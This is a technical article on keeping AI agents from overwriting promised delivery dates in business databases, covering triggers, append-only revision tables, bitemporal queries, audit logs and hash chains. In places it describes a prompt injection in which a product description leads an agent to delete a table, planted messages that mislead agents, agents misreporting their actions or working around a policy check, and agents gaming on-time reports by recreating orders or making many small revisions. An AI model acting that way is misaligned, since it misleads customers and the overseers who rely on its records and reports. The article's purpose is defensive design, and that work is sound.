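A prompt is an especially weak safeguard when the agent reads text from the same database it writes to, because the agent cannot reliably separate data from instructions. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise products, reads a malicious instruction in a product description and deletes the whole table.

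Rules in the tool interface apply even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. The database tool in *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that turns plain-language questions into SQL, blocks nine kinds of statement that would modify the database, including insert, update and delete. This suits an agent that only answers questions, but an agent that handles orders has to write to the database.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) offers a more selective method. Developers declare the order in which tool calls may occur, and the software checks each call while the model is generating it. A company could use this to require an agent to look up the customer's consent before it calls the revision procedure. The rule would not apply to a second agent with different tools or to an employee making changes manually.

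A rule in application code binds more people, but data can still enter by routes that bypass the code. For example, a check on the order screen would miss promised dates that arrive through Oracle's import file.

The database is the strongest place to enforce these rules, but a company that rents its ERP system as a cloud service usually can't add triggers to the vendor's tables. It then has to rely on the vendor's permissions and on the tools it gives its agents, and it should close as many other routes to the data as it can.

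### What models write when they are told the rules

Companies have long kept most of their rules in application code, which programmers review and reuse. Kalumin and Deshpande argued in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (October 2026) that this no longer works when agents write SQL for a single task and then discard it. They tested whether a model could apply the rules itself if told what they were.

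Their database described people and content on a learning site. It had six rules that the table definitions did not state:

- No two posts, texts or videos may share an ID, although they sit in three separate tables.
- No two of them may share a name.
- No two people may share an ID, although ordinary users, students and instructors also sit in three tables.
- No two people may share an email address.
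- An instructor may advise at most five students.
- Everyone with the same role must have the same access profile.

For each rule, the researchers described one insert or update and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL. Each model wrote it five times without seeing the rules and five times with all six rules in the prompt, for a total of 60 trials in each condition. The researchers read and classified the SQL but did not run it.

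| SQL that the models wrote | Rules not stated | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 60 | 4 |
| A condition that skips an invalid write without an error | 0 | 40 |
| A check that raises an error | 0 | 15 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |

When neither the prompt nor the table definitions mentioned the rules, every response was a bare insert or update that would have broken the rule in question. An employee with the same information might well have written the same SQL. The result does show that the models' SQL did not account for even common unstated rules, such as that two people can't have the same ID.

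In 40 of the trials with the rules stated, the model attached a condition to the write, for example that the instructor must have fewer than five students. If the condition fails, the database changes nothing and reports no error. The data stay valid, but an agent that doesn't notice that zero rows changed may report a change that never took place.

In 15 trials the SQL checked the rule and raised an error if the write would break it. Such a check can still fail when two programs write at once. Suppose an instructor with a limit of five students has four, and two agents each try to add another. Both count four before either has saved its change, so both add a student and the instructor ends up with six.

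PostgreSQL can prevent this if the programs use its strictest setting, SERIALIZABLE, and retry when it rejects a conflicting transaction. Only one of the 60 responses did so. Some others locked data to keep competing writers out, and one locked seven of the database's eight tables to add a single row.

Showing the model the rules also made its SQL much longer. For the rule on people's IDs, the SQL averaged 153 words, compared with 16 when the model hadn't seen the rules. A reviewer would have to read it all for every change. In several cases, the SQL also contained unfilled placeholders that could have corrupted the data.

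Counting both kinds of check, 55 of the 60 responses tried to apply the rule. A prompt therefore helps, at least with these two models, but the model has to implement the rule again in each new piece of SQL. The sample is also small, with one scenario per rule. All six rules are state constraints, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would follow a rule about changing a promise.

Ordinary databases handle rules across several tables poorly. The SQL standard has included a general command for such rules since 1992, but Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major database that supports it, Oracle 26ai, with significant limitations. They built a PostgreSQL extension that keeps a compact index of the values each rule depends on. With 256 simultaneous clients, the database added about 79,600 person records per second with the index and 87,700 with no rules at all. With triggers that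 searched the tables, it added 61,900 per second and could still miss violations caused by simultaneous writes.

The prototype works only if every writer calls its special functions, so an agent could bypass it with plain SQL. A company could presumably prevent this with the kind of privileges shown above. The promised date needs none of this, because its trigger compares two values in a single row.

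### Agents that propose and a checker that commits

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, June 2026) describes a design in which agents can't change shared data themselves. Each agent sees only the data it needs and sends proposed changes to a central checker. The checker, which Sterling calls a "meta-agent", is ordinary code with a list of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. It commits a change if the resulting data satisfy every invariant. Otherwise it rejects the change or passes it to a person.

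Sterling gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget alone, but together they cost $105,000, and neither agent can see what the other is doing. The checker receives both proposals, so it approves the first to arrive and blocks the other. Two order agents could make the same mistake by promising the last pallet in the warehouse to different customers.

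Theorem 1 of the paper shows by induction that every state the system can reach from its starting data, *s*₀, satisfies all the invariants in the list *I*.

1. *s*₀ satisfies *I*.
2. The checker replaces the current data *s* with new data *s*′ only if *s*′ satisfies *I*.
3. Therefore, the data satisfy *I* after any number of changes.

The theorem holds whatever the agents propose, whether through error, manipulation or malice, and even if the code that applies their proposals has bugs, because the checker examines the result before committing it. Under Theorem 2, as Sterling informally summarises it, every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, each refusal is recorded with its reason, and nothing in the program alters earlier entries.

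The proofs assume that the data satisfies the invariants at the outset and that every change passes through the checker, so an agent that also had a database password would defeat the design. They also assume that the running software matches the mathematical model, but Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate monitoring layer. A language model produced about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, though Sterling checked it and found errors in earlier drafts. An independent check would be worthwhile before a company relied on the proofs.

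In the extended version, a human supervisor decides the cases that the checker refers to them, and may approve a change that breaks an invariant. The guarantee in Theorem 1 therefore holds only if the supervisor never approves such a change. The proof also assumes that all other activity stops while the supervisor decides, which might be tolerable for a medical decision but would be awkward for a busy order desk.

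Sterling defines an invariant as a test of the new data alone, so every invariant is a state constraint. Like a CHECK, the checker would allow moving order 1042 from 12 May to 19 May because it cannot compare the new date with the old one.

To prevent the overwrite, the checker would have to compare old and new data, as the trigger does. Including earlier promises in the data and requiring the current date to match the latest one would not be enough, because a faulty update could rewrite both the history and the date and still pass the check. An auditor could still find 12 May in the log, but the customer would not be told of the change.

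### Valid dates that are false

A database can check that a date has the right form and was submitted through the permitted route, but not that it is true. An agent misled by a planted message can request a revision to 19 May and give "customer agreed" as the reason. The procedure above would accept that text from any authorised caller. Sterling explicitly excludes badly chosen invariants from the guarantee.

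The wrong-customer writes in the online-shop experiment were also permitted operations on existing accounts, and no rule about dates or formats would have caught them. The street check prevented them when customers were truthful, but anyone who knows the street can pass it, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that a real shop must also authenticate its customers.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules on tool calls guarantee only what someone has written into them. They don't protect the agent's judgement, so misleading text can lead the agent to a bad decision, which it then carries out using only permitted calls.

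Clark and Wilson anticipated the problem by requiring checks against the outside world. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge page on their model, gives the examples of stock, which staff can count, and money, which they can compare with the ledger. A promise has no physical form, so the nearest equivalent is to compare each promised date with the confirmation the company sent the customer.

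That comparison won't show whether the customer agreed to a later date. The 1987 workshop suggested borrowing a method from auditors, who send confirmation slips to the people a transaction affects. A company could write to the customer after each revision, giving both dates and asking for a reply if either is wrong. Some customers will ignore the message, but the company would no longer rely solely on the agent's judgment.

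A constraint is still useful when the new date is false. It can't stop the agent from being misled, but the revision procedure keeps the original date, 12 May, and records who asked for the change and why, so an investigator has a specific claim to test.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Many developers avoid putting rules in the database because the rules are hard to maintain. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, gives an example of a rule that failed although nobody had changed it. A CHECK constraint tested whether a stored text could be read as a row of another table. When someone added a column to that table, the text had too few values, and the database rejected the row even though the text had not changed. CYBERTEC recommends a trigger for this case, since a trigger can be set to test the value only when someone enters or changes it.

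Kalumin and Deshpande point out that each rule enforced by triggers often needs custom code, which developers must write to cover every relevant kind of change and revise when the tables change. Fixed procedures can also be too narrow. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* argues that restricting agents to prepared queries forces developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need.

These are good reasons not to move every business rule into the database. They weigh less against protecting a few commitments there, because revising a promised date is a rare and well-defined operation. An agent can still read orders and update estimates freely while a short trigger blocks overwrites of one column. The company should keep the trigger's code with its other software and test that it still blocks overwrites after every change to the tables.

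Kalumin and Deshpande also propose introducing a rule provisionally. The database at first only reports violations, and the company enforces the rule once the reports show that it is sound. For promised dates, the trigger would log each overwrite for a few weeks without blocking it. If the company found that a nightly import rewrites hundreds of dates, it could repair the import before the trigger started blocking overwrites.

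Staff also need a way to correct honest mistakes. If a clerk types 21 May when the customer was told 12 May, the trigger will protect the wrong date just as it would the right one. The 1987 workshop concluded that a system may need special procedures for returning invalid data to a valid state. Without such a procedure, staff will ask an administrator to switch off the trigger, and while it is off, any account with permission to edit promised dates can overwrite them unnoticed.

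## Append-only fields: replacing a value without erasing it

The trigger and the `revise_promise` procedure shown earlier keep 12 May in a separate list, while the order itself holds only the latest date. A manager who opens the order without knowing about the list sees only 19 May. An append-only field avoids this problem by holding the whole list itself. The database adds each new value after the old ones, which stay readable and unchanged, and software uses the whole list to work out the date for a screen or report. Bookkeepers correct ledgers in much the same way, by adding a second entry to offset a wrong amount and leaving the first on the page.

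### Designs that keep less

The table compares three other designs that look similar, supposing the customer for order 1042 agrees to move delivery from 12 May to 19 May.

| Design | What the database does | What a later reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable field | Refuses the change | 12 May, and no trace of the date the customer agreed to |
| Version counter | Replaces 12 May with 19 May and raises the counter from 1 to 2 | 19 May, and a sign that something changed |
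| Recoverable deletion ("soft delete") | Marks the row for 12 May as deleted and adds a row for 19 May | 19 May on ordinary screens, and 12 May among the deleted rows until a clean-up job removes them |
| Append-only field | Adds 19 May after 12 May | Both dates, in order |

An immutable field suits a fact that cannot change, such as the moment the customer placed the order. It is too strict for a promise, because staff who cannot record an agreed change will write it somewhere else. A counter, like the one Infor keeps, is too loose, because it doesn't record the size of a change. Of two orders that each show one change, one may have slipped by a day and the other by a month. Soft deletion loses the least information, but it is meant to hide the old row, and any program that can mark a row as deleted can also mark the wrong one.

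Thoughtworks (2015), a software consultancy, distinguishes append-only storage, a technique, from what it calls an accumulate-only design, in which a program withdraws a fact by adding a retraction and never updates the original. An append-only table can still be badly designed. For example, if an agent adds "19 May" with no link to "12 May", a reader can't tell whether the new date replaces the first or belongs to a second parcel.

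### The revision table

Suppose the supplier reports its delay on 6 May. A salesperson phones the customer on 7 May, the customer accepts a new date of 19 May, and the salesperson enters it on 9 May.

The smallest useful table has three columns: the order number, the revision number and the promised date. The original promise is revision 1 and the new one is revision 2. These columns preserve both dates but don't explain the change. Two more columns hold the time of recording and the writer's account, which the database fills in from its own clock and login data so that the writer can't choose them. Other columns hold the reason for the change, an approval reference (the number of the recorded decision that allowed it) and the entry that the new one supersedes. The table also needs the day the company told the customer about the promised date and an identifier for the operation, both discussed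 below.

```sql
CREATE TABLE promises (
  order_id       integer NOT NULL REFERENCES orders,
  revision       integer NOT NULL,
  promised_date  date NOT NULL,
  told_on        date NOT NULL,
  recorded_at    timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
  recorded_by    text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  reason         text NOT NULL,
  approval_ref   text,
  supersedes     integer,
  operation_id   uuid NOT NULL UNIQUE,
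  PRIMARY KEY (order_id, revision),
  FOREIGN KEY (order_id, supersedes)
    REFERENCES promises (order_id, revision),
  CHECK (coalesce(supersedes, 0) = revision - 1),
  CHECK (promised_date >= told_on)
);

GRANT SELECT ON promises TO order_agent, service_desk;
GRANT INSERT (order_id, revision, promised_date, told_on, reason,
              approval_ref, supersedes, operation_id)
  ON promises TO service_desk;
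```

Order 1042 now has two rows:

| Revision | Promised date | Told on | Recorded | Writer | Reason | Approval | Supersedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 May | 2 May | 2 May, 10:04 | sales_01 | Order confirmed | – | – |
| 2 | 19 May | 7 May | 9 May, 09:30 | sales_04 | Supplier delay; customer agreed by phone | A-311 | 1 |

The first CHECK requires every entry after the first to reference the entry just before it, and the foreign key requires that earlier entry to exist. Nobody can skip a number or start a second history for the same order. The second CHECK rejects a promised day that had already passed when the company made the promise.

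The table is append-only because the company grants no account the right to update or delete its rows. The table's owner could still do both, so some companies add hash chains that expose later tampering. The company also removes the promised date from `orders`, because two copies would soon differ.

### The original promise, the current promise and the number of changes

A view, which is a stored query that users can read like a table, calculates all three for every order:

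```sql
CREATE VIEW promise_summary AS
SELECT order_id,
  (array_agg(promised_date ORDER BY revision))[1]      AS original_promise,
  (array_agg(promised_date ORDER BY revision DESC))[1] AS current_promise,
  count(*) - 1                                         AS changes
FROM promises
GROUP BY order_id;
```

The first calculation sorts an order's dates by revision number and takes the first. The second sorts them in reverse order and takes the latest date. The third counts the entries and subtracts one for the original promise. Entries that correct errors would need their own label, or they would count as changes too. For order 1042, the view gives an original date of 12 May, a latest date of 19 May and one change.

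With both dates on file, a report can show that the order was six days late against the original promise and a day early against the current one.

Event sourcing applies the same method to the whole order. The program stores every event, such as "order placed", "12 May promised", "supplier delay reported", "19 May promised" and "goods delivered", and calculates the order's current state from them. If *e*ₙ is the latest event and *s*ₙ₋₁ is the state before it, the current state is *s*ₙ = *f*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *f* is the code that applies one event. The program can reconstruct the order as it stood at any point by starting with an empty order and applying each event up to that point in sequence.

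Kleppmann (2015), in *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure*, explains that databases already use a log, an append-only sequence of records in a fixed order, to store data reliably on disk and keep copies in sync. Event sourcing makes such a sequence the company's own record. This introduces a new risk, because a programmer who changes *f* changes the calculated past as well as the present, even though every stored event is intact. A company that only wants to protect its promises can avoid this risk by keeping an ordinary order table with one revision table beside it.

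### What had the company told the customer by 8 May?

The salesperson phoned on 7 May and recorded the call on 9 May, so the question has two answers. A bitemporal database distinguishes them by storing two times for each fact. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when the database recorded it. In the revision table, a promise's valid time starts at `told_on` and lasts until the company tells the customer something else. The transaction time is `recorded_at`.

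This query finds what the company had told the customer by the end of 8 May, using everything the database knows today:

```sql
SELECT promised_date
FROM promises
WHERE order_id = 1042
  AND told_on <= '2026-05-08'
ORDER BY told_on DESC, revision DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The answer is 19 May. To find what the database showed on that day, the query needs one more condition, which leaves out everything recorded later:

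```sql
  AND recorded_at < '2026-05-09'
```

Now the answer is 12 May. If the customer complains that the company broke its promise, the first answer shows what it had promised. The second matters if an agent emailed the customer on 8 May to say that the goods would arrive on the 12th. The agent had repeated the record correctly, and the message was wrong because of the two-day delay in recording the phone call.

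*Temporal Features in SQL:2011* (Kulkarni and Michels, 2012) describes the features that the 2011 edition of the SQL standard added for this. MariaDB, an open-source database vendor, lists three kinds of table. System-versioned tables track the history of changes (transaction time), application-time tables hold values that apply for a limited period, such as sales offers, and bitemporal tables combine the two. A company that switches on only system versioning would get 12 May as its only answer for 8 May and might conclude that it hadn't yet warned the customer.

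A reader can trust `recorded_at` more than `told_on`, because the database sets `recorded_at` but the writer supplies `told_on`. An agent could enter on 14 May that the customer had agreed a week earlier to 19 May, and no constraint could disprove it. The table does show that someone recorded the new promise two days after the old one had failed. A manager could check a weekly list of such entries against phone records and emails.

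### Two agents add revision 2

Suppose the company lets agents add revisions, and two of them handle order 1042 at the same time. One has read the salesperson's notes and prepares an entry for 19 May, while the other has read a message from the warehouse and prepares one for 21 May. Both saw revision 1, so both try to add revision 2.

The primary key allows each order only one revision 2. If two transactions try to insert it at the same time, PostgreSQL makes the second wait until the first ends. The second insertion then fails with an error if the first transaction committed, or goes through if it rolled back. Kalumin and Deshpande explain that the unique index behind such a key provides this locking, which a trigger that searches for duplicates can't do.

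The agent that gets the error should read the order again and reconsider, since the customer may just have accepted 19 May. The writer should have to state which revision it read. If the database picked the next free number instead, there would be no error, and the entry for 21 May would become revision 3 even though the agent that wrote it never saw revision 2.

A recent PostgreSQL feature lacked this safeguard. Its FOR PORTION OF clause would have let a program change a value for part of a period and split the row automatically. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) reproduces the problem in a test version with a racing driver's contract that runs from 2007 to 2013:

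1. One session changes the team for 2007 to 2010 but hasn't yet committed.
2. A second session tries to change the team for 2011 to 2012 and has to wait.
3. The first session commits. The original row now covers only 2007 to 2010, and a new row covers the remaining years.
4. The second session checks the original row, which no longer matches, and cannot see the new one. It updates zero rows and reports no error.

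Locking the period first avoids the loss, but every programmer would have to remember to do it. Peter Eisentraut, a PostgreSQL developer, withdrew the feature on 15 September 2026. In an order system, the fault could have lost a revised promise while the agent still told the customer about it.

Retries can also create duplicate revisions. An agent adds revision 2, the database commits it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it gets an error because revision 2 exists, and it can't tell whether the entry is its own. If it then adds 19 May again as revision 3, the record shows two changes when the customer agreed to one.

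The operation identifier solves this. The software that carries out the agent's tool call generates the identifier before the first attempt and sends the same one with every retry:

```sql
INSERT INTO promises (order_id, revision, promised_date, told_on,
                      reason, approval_ref, supersedes, operation_id)
VALUES (1042, 2, '2026-05-19', '2026-05-07',
        'Supplier delay; customer agreed by phone', 'A-311', 1,
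        '6f1c2a9e-3b57-4d08-9a41-c2e07b5d8f13')
ON CONFLICT (operation_id) DO NOTHING;
```

If the first attempt succeeded, the retry adds nothing, and the software uses the identifier to retrieve the stored entry. It should also compare that entry with the request, in case a bug has reused the identifier for a different date. Another writer's entry has a different identifier, so if two writers try to use the same revision number, the second attempt still produces an error.

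PostgreSQL 19 will add an option, DO SELECT, that lets a single statement insert the row or return the existing one. The developers plan to release that version on 19 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Postgresql Release Notes* (2026).

The identifier fails if the agent restarts the whole task and its software generates a new identifier. Deriving it from the event that caused the revision, for example by using the phone call's reference number, would cover that case too.

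### Ledger and temporal tables in current products

Some databases have insert-only tables built in, including SQL Server since its 2022 version and Azure SQL, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's *Create and use append-only ledger tables* demonstrates one with a log of employees entering a building. The table accepts a new entry but returns an error if someone tries to change the employee's number, and a linked view shows who added each row and when. The block also applies to database administrators. Microsoft acknowledges that someone who controls the machine can still edit the files on disk, although a later verification would detect the change.

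Oracle's immutable tables also accept only new rows, and Oracle's *Tables and Table Clusters* presents them as protection against both insiders and honest mistakes. The protection can have a time limit. For the related "blockchain" type, the statement that creates a table sets one period during which nobody can remove the table and another during which nobody can delete each row. A company would need to make the row period longer than the time a customer has to bring a claim. Oracle can also keep several versions of a row and provide a view of the latest one, according to Oracle's *Blockchain*.

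Other tables let programs keep updating rows and save the old versions automatically, so existing order software doesn't need to be rewritten. In SQL Server's updatable ledger tables, the old row moves to a history table, and a view lists both versions. The view shows a single update as two rows, a deletion of the old version and an insertion of the new one (Microsoft, 2023). But if an agent overwrites 12 May with 19 May, the order screen and the on-time report show only the new date, so the manager and the customer still don't see that it changed.

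Support for the standard's temporal tables is uneven. jOOQ is a Java library for writing SQL for different databases, and its *Temporal tables* lists DB2, MariaDB, Oracle and SQL Server as implementing one or both kinds. MariaDB Enterprise Server has had all three of MariaDB's temporal table types since version 10.4. SAP HANA follows the 2011 standard from version 2.0 SPS03, according to SAP's *Working with Temporal Tables*. PostgreSQL added temporal constraints in version 18, but a company using it would probably still build a revision table like the one above.

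Buyers should check where a product enforces "append-only". Vendure, which makes software for online shops, says its audit trail has no function for changing or deleting entries, but that anyone with direct access to the database could do both. An agent with a database password might therefore be able to alter the trail, although one that works only through the shop's functions can't.

### Ways around the revision table

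An agent or employee can leave every row of the table intact and still make a late order look on time. The simplest way is to write a report that reads the latest value, which can happen without ill intent. For the earlier batch of 100 orders, a report that uses `current_promise` still gives 95% instead of 80%, even though the database preserves the original dates. Oracle's ready-made view of the latest versions makes this mistake easy. Having no column called just "promised date" helps, because whoever writes the report then has to choose between the original and the current promise.

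**Cancelling and recreating the order.** On 11 May, an agent cancels order 1042 and enters the same goods for the same customer as order 1077, promised for 19 May. That date is revision 1 of the new order, so it counts as the original promise, with no changes. The goods arrive on 18 May, a day early. The report omits order 1042 because the company never delivered it.

If this happened to 15 of the 20 late orders in the batch, the report would again show 95%. Counting cancelled orders as failures would lower the figure, but not to the true 80%. The list would then hold 115 orders, of which 80 + 15 = 95 would count as on time, giving 95 / 115 = 83%. To report the true 80%, the company has to link each new order to the one it replaces and use the original promise from the first order in the chain.

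An agent that recreates an order to avoid its promised date won't fill in that link, so someone has to search for recreated orders. A useful search lists pairs in which a customer's order ends and a similar one begins within a few days, especially if the first was about to become late. A person should look at each pair, because some of those customers will have changed their minds and reordered. The search should also cover split orders. If the company ships one chair of six on 12 May and moves the other five to a new order line, that line may get a new promised date.

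**Many small revisions.** Suppose company rules let an agent postpone a delivery by up to two days without approval. The agent moves order 1042 from 12 May to 14, 16, 18 and then 19 May. Each step is within the rule, but together they delay the delivery by a week. The rule should measure each new date from the original promise or from the last date a person approved. The second step, to 16 May, would then count as a four-day delay and need a person's approval.

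The number of changes is a weak warning sign on its own, because a single postponement of a month adds less to the count than four postponements of a day or two. A report should also show the total delay, which for order 1042 is 7 days whether the date moved once or several times. A long series of small revisions may also mean that an agent is copying the current estimate into the promised date whenever the estimate changes.

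A support agent may tell a customer "15 May" but record the date only in a free-text note, such as "Customer OK with 15 May". The revision table then has no entry for that date, so anyone who uses it to check what the company said will get the wrong answer. Requiring a reason for each revision can make this worse, because an agent may type a second date into the reason. A company could have a program search notes and messages for dates missing from the table and pass them to an employee. The program would also find delivery dates for other orders, birthdays and holidays, so the employee would have to sort the list by hand.

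The meaning of the stored dates can change as well. If a company's staff use the column for arrival dates until June and for shipping dates afterwards, each entry stays as it was, but a calculation across both periods is wrong. To prevent this, the company needs to add a new column when staff start recording a different kind of date.

### Storage, queries and migration

Storage is the smallest drawback. If each entry takes 200 bytes, and a company receives a million orders a year and revises half of them once, the table grows by 1.5 million entries a year, or about 300 megabytes before indexes.

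Runaway programs are a bigger worry than normal growth, since nobody can delete the entries they add. Oracle warns that a user could fill the disk by inserting large amounts of data into a table with a long retention period, and it requires a special privilege to set such a period. An agent stuck in a loop could fill the disk by accident, so a company should limit how many revisions an agent can add per hour.

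Queries become easier to get wrong. Order 1042 has one row in `orders` and two in `promises`. If the order is worth $500 and an analyst joins the tables to add up sales, it counts as $1,000. An agent that writes its own SQL could make the same mistake, and the total would look plausible. Giving agents and analysts the view, which has one row per order, avoids this. Rules that compare a promise with other data about the order also become harder to enforce, because a CHECK constraint can't refer to other tables.

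Migration takes the most work. Every program that writes to the old date column has to add a revision instead, including imports that nobody has looked at for years. Existing orders are also difficult because the old column holds only the latest date. If the company copies that date in as revision 1, it may present a changed date as the original promise. The original date may be in a confirmation email. If it isn't, the company should record in the revision's reason that the date came from the old system and that earlier promises are unknown, and should leave the order out of reports on original promises.

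The choice of product affects how hard it is to move existing data into an append-only table, and whether a company can reverse the move. Oracle can now convert an existing table to an immutable one in place. SQL Server requires a new table, and Microsoft recommends copying the data into it in batches of 10,000 to 100,000 rows. A single large copy would slow down every later check for tampering, because the database would have to sort all those rows at once. If the copying fails partway, the new table stays partly filled.

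According to Microsoft's *Ledger considerations and limitations*, a ledger table can't be turned back into an ordinary one, its old rows can't be deleted, and its columns' data types can't be changed. Even when an administrator drops the table, SQL Server only renames it and keeps the data. These limits protect the record of a broken promise if someone tries to remove it, but they also prevent the company from deleting a customer's medical details that an agent has typed into the reason field. Short codes such as "supplier delay" are safer in that field than free text.

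### Which fields to keep this way

An append-only field is worth the extra effort if a customer relies on the value, the value rarely changes, and someone could make themselves look better by changing it. The promised date meets all three conditions.

| Field | Treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Promised date, agreed price, promised refund | Append-only | The customer relies on it, and the company could gain by changing it |
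| Requested date | Append-only if the company measures delays from it | The veterans' hospitals measured waits from a similar date, which schedulers could edit |
| Delivery address | Append-only until the period for complaints ends | Old addresses help to trace a lost parcel, but they are personal data |
| Time of order | Immutable | It happened once |
| Current estimate | Ordinary field that programs may overwrite | It changes often, and the customer has no claim to it |

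If software recalculates the estimate every hour for ten days, each order gets 240 values. For a million orders a year, that is 240 million entries and about 48 gigabytes, most of which nobody will ever read. Keeping estimates and promises in the same list would also make it hard to find the one change that the customer agreed to.

It is still worth saving the date on which an order's estimate first passes the promised date, which takes one extra field per order. For order 1042, this happened on 6 May, and from then on the company knew that the order would probably be late. The salesperson phoned the customer the next day. If the call had come on 12 May instead, the revision table without this field could not show whether the company had just learned of the delay or had known for six days without telling the customer.

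## Audit logs: showing that the history was not altered

The revision table shows that the company first promised order 1042 for 12 May and later for 19 May. But the table's owner can still edit those two rows, so the table can't show that nobody has tampered with them. An audit log helps to show this by recording who did what to which data, when and under what authority.

The revision table stores the business facts. The log records the acts that changed them, as well as acts that the revision table does not record, such as a refused attempt to overwrite a promise or an administrator's change to the permissions.

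Suppose an administrator changes revision 1 from 12 May to 19 May. The revision table alone wouldn't reveal this, but a log that records administrators' changes would. Keeping only a log is also a problem, because it may contain thousands of entries about estimates, failed calls and address changes, and an entry such as "date set to 19 May" doesn't show whether the customer was ever told that date.

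### What to record about an agent's write

Suppose that the salesperson who phoned the customer on 7 May asks an agent to enter the new promise two days later. The log entry needs at least these fields:

| Field | Entry for order 1042 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 May, 09:30:04, from the database's clock | Putting events in order |
| Agent and model | `order_agent`, with its configuration number and exact model version | Finding other changes by the same version if it proves faulty |
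| Acting for | `sales_04` | Finding the person or program that asked for the change |
| Operation | Add revision 2 | Telling a revision from an edit or a deletion |
| Old and new value | 12 May, 19 May | Reconstructing the change |
| Tool call | All arguments, with the operation identifier | Comparing what the agent requested with what happened, and recognising retries |
| Approval | A-311 | Checking who allowed this particular change |
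| Result | Committed | Separating completed changes from refused and failed ones |

The model version matters because an agent can keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it. The "acting for" field may need several names, since one agent can pass a task to another, which then calls an outside service. If the log records only the last of these, an investigator can't trace the request back to the salesperson.

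*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon Web Services, gives a shorter list, which starts with the time, identifiers for the task, agent and session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, and the outcome. For a promised date, a company would have to add the old value, the new value and the approval. It should also treat the reason with caution, because it is the model's own explanation, and Lu and colleagues found that agents can misreport what they have done.

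If a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent followed the rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that software can test mechanically. For example, if a company requires approval for every revision but its log has no approval field, the log can't show whether agents complied, however many entries it has.

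Nian and colleagues also explain why refusals belong in the log. In their example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second version. A log of only successful actions would contain one approved email, and an auditor could not tell whether the agent had fixed a real problem or worked around the check.

When the trigger on order 1042 refuses a change by raising an error, PostgreSQL undoes the whole transaction, including any log entry written as part of it. A successful change and its log entry can share a transaction, but attempts need a log entry written outside it. The software that carries out tool calls can log each call before passing it on and add the result afterwards. If a call has no result in the log, an employee can check whether the change went through.

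An agent should not write its own audit log. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists agents writing their own logs as one of five security problems for which ordinary operating systems offer no ready-made defence.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash.

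A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to all the entries before it. The hash of entry *i* is

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

where *H* is the hash function and *h*(*i* − 1) is the hash of the previous entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, here 0000. The table shows a chain for order 1042. Its hashes are invented and have four characters, whereas a SHA-256 hash usually appears as 64.

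| *i* | Entry | *h*(*i* − 1) | *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 May, 10:04: `sales_01` promises 12 May | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 6 May, 14:20: `order_agent` sets the current estimate to 19 May | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 9 May, 09:30: `order_agent`, for `sales_04`, adds a promise of 19 May under approval A-311 | b40a | 2f93 |

Suppose someone changes "12 May" to "19 May" in entry 1 and leaves everything else alone. An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets d856, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. Replacing the stored hash with d856 doesn't hide the change, because entry 2 still refers to 7c1e.

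An administrator can get around this by rebuilding the whole chain:

1. Change entry 1 and calculate its new hash, d856.
2. Use d856 to calculate a new hash for entry 2, 61cf.
3. Use 61cf to calculate a new hash for entry 3, e07b.

Every link is now valid, and the log shows that the company promised 19 May from the start. The formula is public, and a computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds. Sterling's theorem about log entries has a similar limit because it covers only what the program does.

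Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. If entry 3 recorded an unapproved change, the administrator could delete it, and the first two entries would still form a valid chain ending in b40a.

Both methods fail if someone outside the administrator's control holds the latest hash. An auditor who received 2f93 on the evening of 9 May will notice that the third entry now has the hash e07b, or that no third entry exists. The company could also send the hash to a public timestamping service, save it in a storage account with different administrators, or print it in its confirmation to the customer.

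The company has to send the hash to outside storage often enough. If it does so every evening, an administrator can still rewrite that day's entries undetected before the hash is sent. The company can use the outside hash only to detect that something changed. To recover the original date of 12 May, it needs an outside copy of the entries.

### Merkle trees, signatures and write-once storage

Checking a hash chain means reading every entry, which is slow for a large log and exposes other customers' orders to whoever does the checking. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs until one is left, the root. For four entries:

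```
a = H(entry 1)   b = H(entry 2)   c = H(entry 3)   d = H(entry 4)
        p = H(a, b)                       q = H(c, d)
                      root = H(p, q)
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor that entry and the hashes *d* and *p*. The auditor calculates *c*, then *q*, then the root, and compares the result with a root obtained earlier. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs only 20 such hashes, because each one halves the part of the tree that remains. The customer for order 1042 could run the same check without seeing anyone else's order. The proof shows that the entry is in the log, but not that the log contains every entry about the order.

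A digital signature adds evidence of who sealed an entry or a root. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the private key can rebuild the chain but can't sign the new version, so the key has to be kept out of the administrator's reach, for example in a separate signing service. Signatures don't stop someone from deleting the last few entries, since the signatures on the earlier ones remain valid.

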